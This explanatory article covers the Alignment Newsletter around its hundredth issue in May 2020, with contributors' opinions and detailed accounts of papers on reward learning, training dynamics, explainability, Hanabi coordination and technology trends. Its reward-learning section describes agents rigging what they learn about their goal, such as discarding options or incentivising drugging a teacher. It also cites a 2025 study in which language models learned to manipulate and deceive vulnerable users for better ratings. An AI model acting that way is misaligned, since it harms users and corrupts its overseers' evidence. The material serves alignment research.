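# The Alignment Newsletter in May 2020: The Hundredth Issue and First Readings of GPT-3

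## The newsletter in May 2020 and its hundredth issue

The Alignment Newsletter was a weekly email digest of research on AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what its designers or users want. Rohin Shah started it in April 2018, as a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, and ran it until its last issue in July 2022. He and a few contributors summarized new papers and blog posts, and usually added an opinion on each. The hundredth issue appeared in May 2020. On 28 May, the day after issue #101, OpenAI posted its paper on the language model GPT-3. Shah discussed it in issue #102 on 3 June.

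The newsletter began inside Shah's research group, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), whose members had talked of taking turns finding new papers for one another. Shah (2019), in *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, recalls that he already did this for his own notes and so offered to do it for everybody. He tested the format there for just under two months before making it public. At first he only wanted to tell researchers what to read, but the summaries grew, and some became detailed enough to replace reading the paper. Every item also went into a public spreadsheet, and Shah suggested that readers think of the weekly email as its changelog.

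Summarizers wrote summaries that the work's authors would agree with, then gave their own opinions separately below, under their first names. An item could have opinions from two people. In issue #98 of the Alignment Newsletter, a contributor named Robert summarized and praised the lead paper, and Shah added that he would explain its results differently. Shah deliberately kept strong criticism rare. He estimated about a 90% chance that talking to a work's authors would improve his opinion of it. He also worried that, because nearly everyone in the small field read the newsletter, a mistaken judgment could spread as readers saw each other believing it. He put his harsher remarks in a private edition for CHAI.

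The items at the top of each issue were its highlights, which Shah chose by asking whether most technical alignment researchers would benefit from reading them. A piece could be good or important without meeting this standard. Shah (2021), in *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective*, gives the example of steady progress on learning from human feedback, which could matter a great deal and still not be worth every researcher's time. He also admits that he picked articles partly by how well they fitted his own understanding of alignment, and that other researchers would have picked quite a different set. A highlight from May 2020 is therefore better evidence of what Shah wanted his colleagues to know than of what the field thought important.

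Shah had taken on six new contributors after a call in August 2019, because he could no longer get a full issue out every week by himself. Besides Shah, the credited summary writers in May 2020 included Robert, Nicholas, Zach and Flo. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, read the issues aloud for a podcast version.

Issues came out on Wednesdays. The five around the hundredth are below, with their scores and comment counts on the forum LessWrong in November 2025, according to Shah's index of the series there, *Alignment Newsletter* (2018). Issue #97 takes its title from Grace (2020), *Discontinuous progress in history*, a study of abrupt jumps in past technologies. Issue #101 led with Koehler, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*, an interview from the careers organization 80,000 Hours. Hernandez had also worked on the OpenAI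 study that led issue #99.

| Issue | Date (2020) | Title | Lead item | Score | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #97 | 29 April | Are there historical examples of large, robust discontinuities? | Grace on jumps in technological progress | 15 | 0 |
| #98 | 6 May | Understanding neural net training by seeing which gradients were helpful | A method for tracing which parts of a network help or hurt during training | 22 | 3 |
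| #99 | 13 May | Doubling times for the efficiency of AI algorithms | OpenAI's measurements of the falling compute needed for a fixed level of performance | 29 | 0 |
| #100 | 20 May | What might go wrong if you learn a reward function while acting | A paper on agents that can influence what they learn about their own goal | 33 | 2 |
| #101 | 27 May | Why we should rigorously measure and forecast AI progress | Koehler and colleagues' interview with Hernandez | 15 | 0 |

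### Some machine-learning terms

Shah wrote for people who already knew how machine learning works. A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units in layers. It turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the word "cat". The output depends on the network's parameters, which are numbers that start out more or less random and are adjusted during training. Training uses a procedure called gradient descent to reduce the loss, a number that measures the network's error on a set of examples. 3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network*, part of an online mathematics course, explains this process and calls the loss a "cost function".

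The gradient is a list of how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes. Gradient descent moves every parameter a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

Suppose a network has a single parameter w, and its loss is w². At w = 2, the loss is 4 and the gradient, 2w, is also 4. With a step size of 0.1, w falls by 0.4 to 1.6, and the loss falls to 2.56. The loss drops by 1.44 rather than the 1.6 calculated from the gradient, because the gradient is only a straight-line approximation to a curve. Real training repeats this step many thousands of times over millions of parameters or more, usually estimating the gradient from a small batch of examples each time. The total amount of calculation is called compute.

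Much of the alignment research of 2020 concerned reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting. A reward function scores the outcomes, for instance by the points won in a video game. Training changes the agent's policy, its rule for choosing an action in each situation, to increase the expected reward. In most current systems the policy is a neural network. This procedure doesn't check whether the reward function captures what the designers wanted, and much alignment research starts from that problem.

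### What the hundredth issue held

The hundredth issue of the Alignment Newsletter was headed "Newsletter #100 (!!)" but did not otherwise mark the milestone. Shah wrote retrospectives for the newsletter's anniversaries in April 2019 and April 2021, but not for this issue. It had ten items, of which Shah summarized four, Robert and Nicholas two each, and Flo and Zach one each. The only highlight was the theoretical paper on learning a reward function while acting.

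The technical alignment section followed the highlight and began with interpretability, the attempt to understand what a trained network is doing and why. Peter Hase and colleagues had tested whether five methods for explaining a model's decisions help people predict those decisions. They recruited 32 students with some background in computer science and used two models. One predicted people's income from a table of facts about them, and the other classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. After 16 worked examples, each student had to predict the model's output on new inputs, or how a particular change to an input would affect the output.

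The explanations produced only two statistically significant improvements. LIME raised accuracy on the income data from about 70% to 80%, and an approach based on prototypes raised it from 63% to 73% when students predicted the effect of a change. The students' ratings of the explanations did not match how much the explanations had helped them. Robert welcomed the study and thought that a larger sample would have shown a few more of the methods to work. That may be right, but the researchers also made about twenty comparisons at the usual 5% threshold without correcting for their number, so chance alone would produce about one "significant" result even if no method worked. Robert's point about the ratings is stronger. When a model's behavior is messy, a true explanation of it will be messy too, and people may prefer a clean one that is false.

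In the other interpretability paper, Alexander Mott and colleagues built the explanation into the agent. Their Atari-playing agent could see the screen only through a narrow attention mechanism, so a researcher could watch where it looked. It often checked the score display. It also watched fixed points on the screen until an object crossed them, which the researchers called "tripwires". The agent still played a fair number of the games competitively. Robert thinks this design gives a firmer guarantee than explanations added afterwards, because the highlighted parts of the screen are the ones the agent actually uses to make decisions.

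The next item was a guide to careers in AI governance for Europeans, which Shah summarized in full as "Exactly what it sounds like." After it came a guide to the broader impact statements that NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, had begun to require in every paper submitted in 2020. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues wrote it for researchers who had never written such a statement. They advised authors to concentrate on impacts that are significant, neglected and tractable, to cover harms as well as benefits, and to say how uncertain they are. They told authors to ask how the research could affect applications of machine learning, what those applications would do to society, and what further research or other initiatives could improve the result. They also urged researchers to read the literature on technology governance and to think about impact during the project.

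Nicholas was glad that NeurIPS was trying the requirement, though he did not expect it to ensure good outcomes. He thought machine learning was at or near the point where individual papers would start to have large effects in the world. He added that explicit probabilities are often more useful than words like "might" or "could".

Half of the issue fell under "Other progress in AI", which covered work not directly related to alignment. Shah included it because he thought a good picture of how machine learning was developing would help alignment researchers. Three of the papers dealt with agents that must cooperate or negotiate with others, and two of these used Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25 in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Two copies of an agent that train together tend to invent conventions that a stranger cannot know, such as using a hint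 about red to mean "play your newest card". Hengyuan Hu and colleagues therefore shuffled the names of the colors for one of the two players during training, to prevent conventions tied to a particular color. Their agents averaged 15.75 points with non-expert human players, compared with 9.15 for agents trained the ordinary way. Shah noted that he scores around 17 to 22 with new players. He called the result healthy for a method that uses no human data, but doubted that it would carry over to settings without such obvious symmetries.

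Adam Lerer and colleagues also improved Hanabi agents, by letting them search through possible continuations during play. They reported informally that this made the agents more robust when playing with a human. Flo suspected that search only prevents blunders in unfamiliar positions, and still expected that agents would need some model of human behavior to cooperate with people. The third paper, by Yichuan Charlie Tang, trained a simulated car to merge into traffic among many kinds of driver. Shah noted that Tang had tested the car only with the drivers it had trained with.

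Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues trained cells on a grid to grow into a picture and repair it after damage. Each cell follows the same rule and reacts only to its neighbors. Zach tried their code and grew a regenerating Patrick Star, a cartoon starfish.

The issue closed with a paper by Tianhe Yu and colleagues on training one network for several tasks at once. They attribute poor results to the combination of three conditions: the gradients of two tasks point in opposing directions, one gradient is much larger than the other, and the loss curves sharply. In the earlier example with the loss w², a step down from w = 2 reduces the loss by 1.44 instead of the 1.6 the gradient predicts, while a step of the same size up the curve increases it by 1.76. So when the larger gradient dominates, its task gains less than expected and the other task loses more. Their method removes from each gradient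 the part that opposes the other. If g₁ and g₂ conflict, training replaces g₁ with g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂, which is at right angles to g₂ and so, to a first approximation, no longer harms the second task. The method improved results, and the researchers checked that the conditions of their theorems held in the networks they trained. Nicholas liked that check, but wrote that showing that the three conditions explain the improvement would require switching each of them on and off while holding everything else fixed.

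### Readers and later history

On 5 April 2019 the newsletter had 889 subscribers, of whom just over half opened a typical issue. Shah did not know who most of them were, since he thought at most 100 to 200 could be researchers in AI safety and strategy. Of 25 subscribers he looked up at random, six were researchers with no publicly obvious interest in existential risk, and he could not easily find another five. By April 2021 the newsletter had 2,443 subscribers and an open rate of about 39%, so the number of people opening an issue had roughly doubled, from about 450 to 950. The count for May 2020 was presumably somewhere in between. Early in the pandemic the open rate varied from under 20% to over 40% between issues, for reasons Shah never discovered.

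The forum figures in the table are a poor measure of how many people read an issue, because subscribers got it by email. Few people commented on the forum. Issue #100 has the highest score of the five but only two comments. One reader, replying to the 2019 retrospective, suggested that people rarely commented because email subscribers would never see a comment on the forum, and because a newsletter that avoids harsh verdicts gives people little they urgently want to correct. Some issues did start arguments. Issue #80, on why AI risk might be solved without extra help from people focused on the long-term future, has 95 comments.

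By April 2021, more than half of the newsletter's nine contributors had stopped writing summaries, and Shah let the contributor program lapse because he preferred to cover fewer items at greater length. The audience grew slowly, to over 2,600 subscribers in May 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* page. Issue #172 was titled "Sorry for the long hiatus!", and #173, of 21 July 2022, was the last. By then Shah had joined the AI company DeepMind, now Google DeepMind. In his EA Forum profile as of May 2026, he describes himself as a research scientist on the company's technical AGI safety team, which works on the safety of AI systems with broadly human-level abilities.

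## Theory and experiments: learning a goal while acting, and how networks train

A hand-written reward function seldom captures what its designers want, so many researchers have turned to agents that learn a reward function from people, by watching them or asking them questions. The hundredth issue's highlight, *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020), studied agents that do this while already acting to maximize whatever they learn. A person's answer then affects the agent's score, so the agent can gain by changing the answer.

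### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

In their framework, a learning process is any rule that takes the full history of an agent's actions and observations and returns a probability for each possible reward function. The agent follows the policy with the highest expected score, but the reward function that does the scoring depends on the policy too:

value of policy π = Σ P(h | π) × [ Σ P(R | h) × R(h) ]

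The outer sum runs over complete histories h, and the inner one over reward functions R. A process is riggable if the choice of policy changes the reward function that the agent will end up with on average. It is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent's actions can reveal but not alter. In symbols, with μ standing for a possible environment:

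P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

The history matters here only as evidence about which environment the agent is in.

Their running example is a child who asks one parent for career advice and adopts the answer, "banker" or "doctor", as a goal. If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask, and the process is riggable. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the process is unriggable, because the chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks. It is still influenceable, because the choice of parent determines the career whenever the parents disagree.

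In issue #100 of the Alignment Newsletter, Shah illustrated the danger with a story about a robot and some fruit. The numbers here are added for illustration. Alice prefers either apples or bananas, and the robot gives each a probability of one half. It watches what she eats, infers that she prefers that fruit, and tries to fetch her another. It scores 1 if it delivers the inferred favorite. Apples are easy to grip, so the robot succeeds with them 90% of the time, compared with 50% for bananas. If it leaves both fruits out, Alice eats her favorite and the expected score is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. The robot could instead throw the bananas away first, which lowers its score by 0.1. Alice then eats an apple because there is nothing else, and the robot infers that she prefers apples. The expected score is now 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.80, so a robot that maximizes expected score throws the bananas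 away.

This is worse whichever fruit Alice really prefers. By her standards, the robot earns 0.8 instead of 0.9 if she prefers apples, and −0.1 instead of 0.5 if she prefers bananas. In an extreme form of this, which Armstrong and colleagues call "sacrificing reward with certainty," the agent follows one policy although another would guarantee a better result under every reward function it might learn. The fruit robot meets that definition only on average, since a robot that leaves both fruits out can still drop one and score nothing. The researchers prove that an agent following its best policy never does this if its learning process is unriggable. For any riggable process, some relabeling of the reward functions would make the agent sacrifice reward with certainty.

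An agent can still gain by manipulating an unriggable learning process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can press a switch that makes it earn the reward if its side loses instead. The chance of ending up with "white should win" as its goal is one half with or without the switch, so the process is unriggable. The agent presses the switch anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. In Shah's version, a student gets a teacher to set early deadlines for easy projects and late ones for hard projects, which suits the student without changing the proportion of early deadlines.

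The proposed repair fixes one information-gathering policy in advance and scores the agent by what the original process would have learned if the agent had followed that policy. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to instructions in an envelope. An agent told to maximize "the reward someone will write in this envelope within the hour" can write its own reward. If the instruction refers to what someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, the agent gains nothing by forging a note. For the fruit robot, the fixed policy could be to leave both fruits out and watch. Throwing away the bananas then no longer makes Alice count as an apple lover, so this plan earns 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.1) = 0.35. Leaving both out still earns 0.70, so the robot does that.

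Armstrong and colleagues tested the repair on a small grid. Money worth 10 to a banker lay on one side of the agent's starting square, and a stethoscope worth 1 to a doctor lay on the other. Each step subtracted 0.1 from the agent's score. The father stood one square away and the mother two. The repaired agent's fixed policy was to walk to the mother, so her answer counted as correct. An ordinary agent took its goal from whichever parent it asked first, and weighted both goals equally if it asked neither.

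| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent's plan | Score by its own learned goal | Score by the mother's answer | Repaired agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer an independent coin toss | Ask the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
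| Always the same answer, equally likely to be either | Ask the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the top row, the ordinary agent can already predict the mother's answer, but its learning rule registers only answers she has actually given. It walks over to ask, which lowers its reward by 0.4 under both reward functions, a true case of sacrificing reward with certainty. When both parents would say "doctor", it avoids them, because asking would commit it to the goal that yields less reward. The researchers chose these situations to bring out each failure, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a realistic system would run into them. It does show that a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm finds the manipulations the theory predicts.

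The paper acknowledges that this fix has a drawback. A process that lets people correct it while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable process must decide a great deal in advance, though much of the appeal of learning a reward function was avoiding that.

Uninfluenceability also doesn't protect the teacher, as a reader pointed out in a comment on Armstrong's *Learning and manipulating learning* (2020), a less technical account of the paper. An agent whose reward function is permanently fixed as the amount its teacher smiles can't change that function, but it has an incentive to drug the teacher. One of the paper's theorems also suggests that uninfluenceability offers limited protection. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same optimal behavior. The chess player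 who presses the switch is therefore also optimal under some uninfluenceable process, although the reward functions involved may be strange mixtures (in the career example, one and a half times "banker" minus half of "doctor").

### Shah's diagnosis and Armstrong's replies

Shah would have explained the problem differently. He thought it arises because training improves the actor but not the rule that updates beliefs about the reward, so the actor learns to exploit the rule. Alice's preference was never ambiguous, but the rule did not account for whether she had a choice. He thought most reward-learning systems of the time could fail this way, given a powerful enough optimizer.

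*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) found a similar failure in language models trained with simulated users' ratings as the reward. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users into rating them well. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to single them out and behaved properly with everyone else. The experiments show what such training encourages, but because the users were simulated, they don't show how many real people would be manipulated or deceived.

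Shah preferred assistance games, also known as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In an assistance game, a person and a robot share one reward function, which only the person knows. Designers train the robot to maximize its expected reward under its initial beliefs, so it benefits from seeking good information but not from corrupting it. Once the bananas were gone, the robot would not treat Alice's choice of the apple as evidence. It would expect a reward of 0.35 from throwing the bananas away, as under Armstrong's repair, and would leave both fruits out.

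What the robot learns then depends on its starting assumptions about how behavior reflects preferences. Shah gave an example in the comments on Armstrong's post *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences* (2020). A robot that assumes people are roughly rational might give someone heroin as a test, see them ask for more, and conclude that it should keep supplying it. The robot would be acting on a false belief about what the person wants, even though it had not rigged the learning process.

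In *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* (2020), Armstrong argues that this is nearly the whole problem, and that a prior over preferences is of little use without the right rule for updating it. He gives the example of a diner who keeps ordering the same dish and praising it. This is normally good evidence that the diner likes the dish, but it is much weaker evidence if the diner owes money to the mobster who owns the restaurant.

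He also doubted that training the actor and the update rule together would help if they shared a bad assumption. Suppose a robot works out that a person would refuse heroin if asked first, but would want it after being forced to take some. If the robot assumes that people always know their own reward function, it has to find a reward function that makes both answers correct, such as one on which heroin is good for people who have already been forced to take it. Forcing the person to take heroin could then be the best policy, even though no part of the robot has tricked another.

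Shah replied that he had meant only that an optimal policy for an assistance game will not rig the learning process relative to that game's own prior. He agreed that inferring preferences by assuming people are rational would probably be unsafe, and that assistance games did not come close to meeting some of Armstrong's challenges. Armstrong added a note to his post saying he had misunderstood Shah's point. He still warned that a process can look like ordinary updating and be entirely riggable, for example "start at 50–50 and believe whatever the programmer says". By the end they disagreed mainly about emphasis. Assistance games remove one reason for an agent to corrupt its evidence, but someone still has to specify correctly what human behavior is evidence of.

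### Which parameters help during training

Issue #98 had led with a paper on training itself. Researchers usually follow training through a single number, the loss, and Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, divided each change in that number among the network's parameters. Their method, Loss Change Allocation, multiplies each parameter's gradient by the distance the parameter moved:

allocation = gradient × (new value − old value)

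A negative allocation means the parameter helped reduce the loss on that step, and a positive one means it helped increase the loss. Adding the allocations over all parameters and steps gives the total change in loss. Because the gradient changes during a step, Lan and colleagues took a weighted average of its values at the start, middle and end of each step, and used finer divisions where needed. In the earlier example with the loss w², the starting gradient alone gives −1.6 for a step from 2 to 1.6, while the average gives the true change, −1.44.

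Two of the small networks learned to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, and the other two learned to classify small color photographs from CIFAR-10. At a typical step, between 50% and 58% of the parameters helped, depending on the network and training method. Which parameters helped changed from step to step, and most helped on about half of the steps.

Whole layers could hurt too. In ten repeated runs of ResNet, one of the CIFAR-10 networks, the first and last layers increased the loss during training, while every other layer reduced it. The last layer of the other CIFAR-10 network also increased the loss under the same training method, but every layer of both main MNIST networks reduced it. Freezing ResNet's last layer at its random starting values lowered the final loss. Freezing the first layer did not, because the other layers then helped less.

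Shah's alternative explanation, in issue #98 of the Alignment Newsletter, starts from three changes to the method that would make every allocation negative (or zero). They were to measure the loss on the same small batch that the network had just trained on, to use only the starting gradient, and to train by plain gradient descent. The reason is a line of algebra. Plain gradient descent moves a parameter by −η × g, where η is the step size, or learning rate, and g is the gradient on the batch. Multiplying this movement by the same gradient gives

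allocation on the batch = −η × g²

which can never be positive. Lan and colleagues measured the loss on the full training set, whose gradient G may point the other way. The allocation is then −η × g × G. With a learning rate of 0.1, a batch gradient of 0.3 and a full-set gradient of −0.1, the parameter moves by −0.03. This changes the loss by about −0.009 on the batch and +0.003 on the full set.

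Shah guessed that such mismatches were the main reason why about half of the parameters hurt. There are many ways to improve the loss on a tiny batch, but few of them also help on the whole training set, so most movements are about as likely to raise the overall loss as to lower it. The paper also found that different layers tend to make their best progress on the same steps, and Shah suggested that this happens because some batches are easier to learn from than others.

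The paper's own results give Shah's guess mixed support. One MNIST network trained without momentum, a common technique that carries part of each update over into the next. This removed one possible source of positive allocations, yet only 54% of the network's parameters helped, which fits his explanation. But changing the batch size within a reasonable range hardly affected the share that helped in ResNet, even though larger batches should be less noisy.

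Noise from the batches can't fully explain why some layers hurt. Lan and colleagues note that the batch gradient equals the full-set gradient on average, so −η × g × G averages −η × G², which is never positive. With noise alone, every layer would therefore help on average. They suspected that the last layer was lagging behind the others. With the momentum they used, each update uses information that is on average nine steps old. When they reduced this delay for the last layer alone, it began to help, almost in proportion to the reduction. Its neighbors then began to hurt, and the network as a whole did no better.

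The allocations only show where the loss went up or down, and experiments like these are needed to find out why. Shah proposed a cleaner experiment that would start from the version in which every value is negative and undo one change at a time. He thought it would make a good first project for someone entering the field. Calculating the allocations takes a lot of computation because it requires gradients over the entire training set at every step, and the paper had tested the method only on small image classifiers.

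### Two tests with human participants

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020), the hundredth issue's study of explanations, was unusually careful about what it measured. Hase and Bansal tested students before and after showing them explanations, to give each method a baseline. They also made sure that the model was wrong on half of the test items, so a student who always gave the right answer would have predicted the model no better than chance. In the test with new inputs, the explanations covered different examples from the ones the students had to predict, so they could not reveal the answers.

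The study's main weakness was its small size. For LIME, which approximates a model around one input with a simple weighted sum, the 95% confidence interval for the gain on the income data ran from about 2 to 20 points. For the prototype approach, which points to a similar known case, the interval for the gain in predicting the effect of a change ran from about 1 to 18. Neither gain would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. The intervals for the other methods are about as wide, so the study could easily have missed real gains of five points. The prototype approach is also a separate model with its own predictions, so it is hard to compare with methods that explain an existing model.

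The finding on ratings needs the same caution. On the film reviews, LIME got the highest average rating, 4.8 out of 7, but improved accuracy by one point. Hase and Bansal estimate that, for those reviews, a rise in rating from 4 to 5 goes with a change in accuracy of between −3 and +5 points. These results are a good reason not to rely on ratings alone, though they don't show that ratings are useless.

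Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) studied how an agent can cooperate with a partner it has never met. Their Hanabi paper, *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, begins with a simpler game, in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine, and fail when they meet a partner who settled on another. The sensible choice is the 0.9 lever, because a stranger can find it too. Their method, Other-Play, leads agents to such choices, and the color shuffling in Hanabi is one case of it.

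Other-Play had a large effect on how well agents played with other AI agents. Agents trained with the basic method scored 24 out of 25 with their training partner, but only 2.5 with agents from separate training runs. Other-Play raised the second score to 15.3. Adding an extra training task designed for Hanabi raised it to 22.1, compared with 17.7 for the extra task without Other-Play. These comparisons isolate the effect of Other-Play well because the rest of the training stayed the same.

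In a smaller test with humans, twenty members of a board-game club each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a conventionally trained agent, knowing nothing about either. The Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 points. It did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two, which is unlikely to be luck. But teams still lost all their lives in 45% of its games, compared with 85% for the conventional agent, and the researchers counted the points scored before those losses. The conventional agent was also a ready-made model from an earlier project, so color shuffling may not account for the whole difference. For comparison, a hand-coded agent that other researchers had designed to play well with people had averaged about 15 points. Hu and colleagues had to supply the symmetries themselves and left the task of discovering them with an algorithm to future work.

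## Measured trends: jumps in technology and the falling cost of training

The lead items in issues #97, #99 and #101 concern how fast AI improves and whether it is likely to improve in sudden leaps. Researchers disagreed about this, and the choice of safety research depends partly on the answer. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in April 2020) draws on the history of other technologies, from pyramids to superconductors. Grace summarized the results in the post that led #97.

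### Jumps worth a century of progress

AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years ahead of the earlier trend the progress arrived. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by 2 units a year. If a new machine now reaches 800, that is 100 years of progress at the old rate in 5 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The same calculation works for exponential growth. If a technology has been doubling every ten years and then improves eightfold in one year, it has made 30 years of progress in one, a discontinuity of 29 years.

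A discontinuity counts as moderate from 10 years and large from 100. Grace also judged whether each one was "robust", meaning a clear break from an established trend. If the earlier data are sparse or erratic, nobody should be surprised when the next point misses the line. Her post speaks of 37 trends at the start and 38 in its summary, and the statistics use 38. Ten events produced large, robust discontinuities:

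| Event | Year | What jumped | Approximate size in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern | 1858 | Size of ships | 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | The same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
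| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

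Five more events caused robust discontinuities of 10 to 100 years. Jumps of about this size include 19 years in airspeed from the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft in 1956, 35 years in altitude from pellets shot into space in 1957, and about 30 years in the height of freestanding structures from the Burj Khalifa. Another 48 events departed from a trend by at least ten years, but the trend was too unclear for the gap to mean much.

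The transatlantic flight came from fairly steady progress. Passenger liners had been getting slowly faster for about eighty years. Airplanes were improving more quickly, but none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles nonstop. The first that could averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace points out that the Wright brothers' 1903 plane, at 30 miles an hour, would have been only about six years ahead of the ships if it had had the range. Similarly, a ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can cross an ocean only if it starts extremely fast, and the first to cross was bound to beat airplanes by a wide margin. Someone following the records for rockets and airplanes could have predicted this.

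The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts judged the trend in ship size from the Royal Navy's largest warships. If that trend was exponential, the Great Eastern was some 400 years ahead of its time. But the warships' growth was closer to a hyperbola that would reach infinite size in the late 1860s, and by that curve the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early. Even a jump that Grace classed as robust can therefore shrink by a factor of thirty when the researcher fits a different curve to the same data.

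Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither had a discontinuity of even ten years. Chess programs' ratings rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, was a few years ahead of the previous entries, though it could be compared with only two years of earlier results.

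### How common are such jumps?

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust discontinuity. AI Impacts chose the trends by looking for jumps. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers collected about ninety suggestions from friends, readers and people responding to a bounty, searched Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs, and then pursued the cases for which they could find data. A sample chosen this way should contain more jumps than a random one, so 32% is at best an upper bound for technology in general. Even that bound is rough, because the researchers covered some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps in the rest.

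Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had also studied the Great Eastern, tried to avoid this problem later in 2020. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, read briefly about each, and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have one and 18 probably did not. He judged the discontinuity to be "big" for 12 of the 50 technologies (24%). He guessed that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, or 4 of the 50 (8%). AI Impacts had studied eight of the same technologies and found discontinuities in three, so the guess is plausible.

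Sempere's sample is better for estimating a base rate, but his measurements are worse. He relied on his own judgment and suspected that his interest in discontinuities made him see too many. Wikipedia's editors also tend to list technologies that mattered, which may favor those that improved in sudden jumps. For AI, he raised his estimate to about a 30% chance of a large, robust discontinuity at some point, with perhaps a 2% chance each year if one was going to happen at all. He admitted that he had no principled way of reaching these estimates.

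On these figures, a sudden leap in AI is unlikely in any particular year, but such leaps are too common in history to rule one out. AI Impacts measures them in years of progress ahead of the trend, which is a hard test to meet when the trend is already fast. In Koehler and colleagues' interview, Danny Hernandez of OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest AI training runs was growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, a training run would need ten billion times as much compute as expected to be ten years ahead. AI could therefore change very quickly, and leave people little time to react, without a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense.

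### The compute needed to match AlexNet

Researchers usually report progress in algorithms as a higher score on some benchmark, which mixes the effect of better methods with the effect of more compute. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, the study that led #99, held the score fixed and measured how much compute it took to reach it. Their target was AlexNet's own performance on ImageNet's labeled photographs, where the right label was among the network's top five guesses 79.1% of the time. They trained open-source versions of later networks until each reached that level, and calculated

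training compute = operations per image × images per pass through the data × number of passes

EfficientNet-b0, a 2019 network, needed 1/22 as many passes as AlexNet and half as many operations per image, a 44-fold reduction in compute. Hernandez and Brown used training figures from the network's developers for this calculation. GoogLeNet, an earlier design, needed 1/11 as many passes as AlexNet, but each pass took about 2.6 times as much compute, so the overall reduction was 4.3-fold.

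A 44-fold gain over seven years is about 5.5 doublings (2^5.5 ≈ 45), or one every 15 months or so. Hernandez and Brown report 16 months. A small difference is expected because they give the period only in whole years, as seven in the text and six in a table. In OpenAI's summary of the work, Moore's law means that the cost of computation halves every two years, which gives a gain of 2^3.5, or about 11, over seven years. The two gains multiply, so training a network to AlexNet's level should have become nearly 500 times cheaper.

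Some listings of the 80,000 Hours episode give the efficiency gain as 25-fold instead of 44-fold. Both numbers come from the same measurements. The most efficient network up to 2018, a version of ShuffleNet, needed 25 times less compute than AlexNet, and EfficientNet raised the figure to 44 in 2019. Hernandez recorded the interview before the paper came out and used the earlier number. The paper also uses 25 when comparing efficiency with a compute trend that ends in 2018.

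Hernandez and Brown made rougher estimates for other tasks:

| Task | Systems compared | Fall in training compute | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, at a higher accuracy | ResNet-50 and EfficientNet | 10-fold | 4 years | 17 months |
| English–French translation | Seq2Seq and the Transformer | 61-fold | 3 years | 6 months |
| Translation, from a stronger starting point | GNMT and the Transformer | 9-fold | 1 year | 4 months |
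| Go | AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | 8-fold | 1 year | 4 months |
| The video game Dota 2 | OpenAI Five and its rerun | 5-fold | 2 months | 25 days |

The Go and Dota figures each show one research group improving its own recent system, so they give little reason to expect such rates to last for years. The second ImageNet result is more useful because it shows that the 16-month figure did not depend much on the accuracy chosen.

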